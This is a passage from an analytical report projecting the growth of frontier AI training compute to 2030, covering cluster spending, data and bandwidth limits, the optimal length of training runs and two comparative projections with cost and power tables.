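A cluster large enough to continue the fourfold trend would cost more in 2030 than Amazon's capital expenditure in 2026. Pilz and colleagues thought spending that much was possible, but only if AI products earned enough to justify it. Epoch AI's 2024 study mostly didn't address investment.

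In the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the largest cluster in 2030 has $200 billion of hardware. That figure falls to $30 billion if AI progress disappoints and investment levels off, and rises to about $1 trillion if investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon.

So far, the two leading developers are spending fast enough to stay on the higher path. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. However, both companies depend on investors, whose willingness to fund them can change much faster than power stations can be built.

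Developers may also decide that a very large run is not worth the money. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about a ninth of Astra's total. The company's largest models may have used more, but the statement shows that a developer can compete near the frontier with far smaller runs.

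Safety commitments could slow growth too. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on pretraining loss, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but points out that pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

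### Data and communication

Text is a less immediate limit. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contained about 500 trillion tokens, roughly 30 times the largest known training set. Training a model 30 times larger on 30 times as much text would take 900 times the compute, or up to 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is a third of the compute that the fourfold trend would reach in 2030, so developers would need to add images, video or text written by other models to stay on that trend.

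The shortage could begin earlier for models that activate few of their parameters, because they need more text for the same compute. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and estimates that developers would have less than a quarter of the data it would need.

Training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would also hit the communication limits described earlier, though *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) suggests that developers could exceed that scale by processing more text in each training step.

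### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

Longer training supplied about a third of past growth in compute, and it is the one source with a clear economic ceiling. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now or wait for better chips and then train for less time. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* turns this choice into a formula. If the run starts at time S and must end at T, and price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, the compute per dollar is proportional to:

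**e^(gS) × (T − S)**

Starting a training run later gives it faster hardware but leaves less time before a fixed end date. The product of hardware speed and run length is highest when the run length, T − S, equals 1/g, where S is the start date, T is the end date and g is the yearly rate of improvement. Counting hardware improvements alone, *The Longest Training Run* uses a g of 0.281 a year and calculates a best length of 3.55 years.

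Methods also improve while a developer waits, and their rate of improvement adds to g. In its latest calculation, Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35× a year and methods 3×. The natural logarithms of these rates are 0.30 and 1.10, which sum to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 6 to 14 months.

The answer depends mostly on algorithmic progress, for which estimates vary widely:

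| Yearly gain from better methods | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| 1.57× | 16 months |
| 3× | 8.6 months |
| 10× | 4.6 months |

The length of frontier training runs has been growing about 1.4× a year. At that rate, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from 2025 to 2029. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* uses a looser limit of one year, which runs would reach in about 2029. It found that training compute had grown 4.8× a year since 2020, but would have grown only 3.2× a year if all runs had been the same length.

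Readers on the forum LessWrong replied to *The Longest Training Run* that a developer can upgrade hardware and software during a run, so starting early doesn't mean missing all later improvements. Epoch AI now accepts that developers can add new chips partway through. But even if upgrades entirely removed the benefit of waiting for better hardware, the limit would rise only from 8.6 to 10.9 months. Progress in methods matters more, and the same readers agreed that big changes to a model's design or data mainly help new runs.

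Developers could also make up for the lost growth by training on more chips spread across several sites, with the sites exchanging gradients once per training step. OpenAI already did this with GPT-4.5, and Google did it with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Data centers thousands of kilometers apart could train a very large model together. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 11,000-kilometer loop of fiber connecting sites across the United States. Each exchange of signals would take about 0.11 seconds, allowing 240 million training steps in 300 days. At 60 million tokens per step, that is enough for a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

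The connections also need enough bandwidth. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, sending the gradients through one large network switch would take about 5 seconds and limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected that more and better switches would let sites support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and that they would cost little compared with the chips.

Running training across several sites gives a run access to more chips, but it doesn't increase the world's supply. The computing power behind the largest runs has grown about 2.4× a year, and Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world total grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. For training compute to grow fourfold a year without longer runs, developers would have to use a rising share of the world's chips. They could do that for several years, since Astra's cluster was equivalent to less than 2%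 of the chips working at the end of 2025.

### Two projections from 2026 to 2030

Both projections start with GPT-6 Astra at 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2026. OpenAI has not said how long the run took. 100,000 GB200s would take 109 days at 40% utilization and 16-bit precision.

In the first projection, the fourfold trend continues and training time can grow to Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months. In the second, training time stays at 109 days and spending on the cluster grows 1.5× a year. This raises the cost of the hardware from about $5 billion to $27 billion, close to Epoch AI's scenario of disappointing progress. Price-performance improves 1.38× a year in both projections, so compute in the second grows 1.5 × 1.38, or 2.07×, a year.

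| September | Fourfold trend | Flat time, slower spending | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | none |
| 2027 | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.9× |
| 2028 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 3.7× |
| 2029 | 6.0 × 10²⁸ | 8.3 × 10²⁷ | 7.2× |
| 2030 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10²⁸ | 14× |

The next table shows what each 2030 run would need. It uses the earlier estimates of $88,000 and 2,400 watts per chip for a complete site, and assumes energy efficiency improves 30% a year.

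| | Astra, 2026 | Fourfold trend, 2030 | Flat time, slower spending, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 109 days | 262 days | 109 days |
| H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 27 million | 4.6 million |
| Cost of the site or sites | $8.8 billion | $260 billion | $45 billion |
| Power | 240 MW | 9 GW | 1.5 GW |

Longer training accounts for a factor of 2.4 in the 14-fold gap, and higher spending for the remaining factor of 5.8. To stay on the fourfold trend without lengthening its runs, a developer would need 65 million H100-equivalents, about 22 GW of power and more than $600 billion.

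Switching to 8-bit training could roughly halve the number of chips, but only once, and OpenAI may already have done so for Astra.

The slower projection is easily within reach. Colossus 2 already has almost two-thirds of the power that projection requires, and the record has recently grown at a similar rate. The fourfold trend is physically possible, but a developer would have to increase spending on its largest cluster about 2.3× a year, secure 9 GW of power and accept much longer runs, even while smaller models remain competitive. A result between the two seems most likely. On the slower path, the largest run would not reach 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP until 2034.
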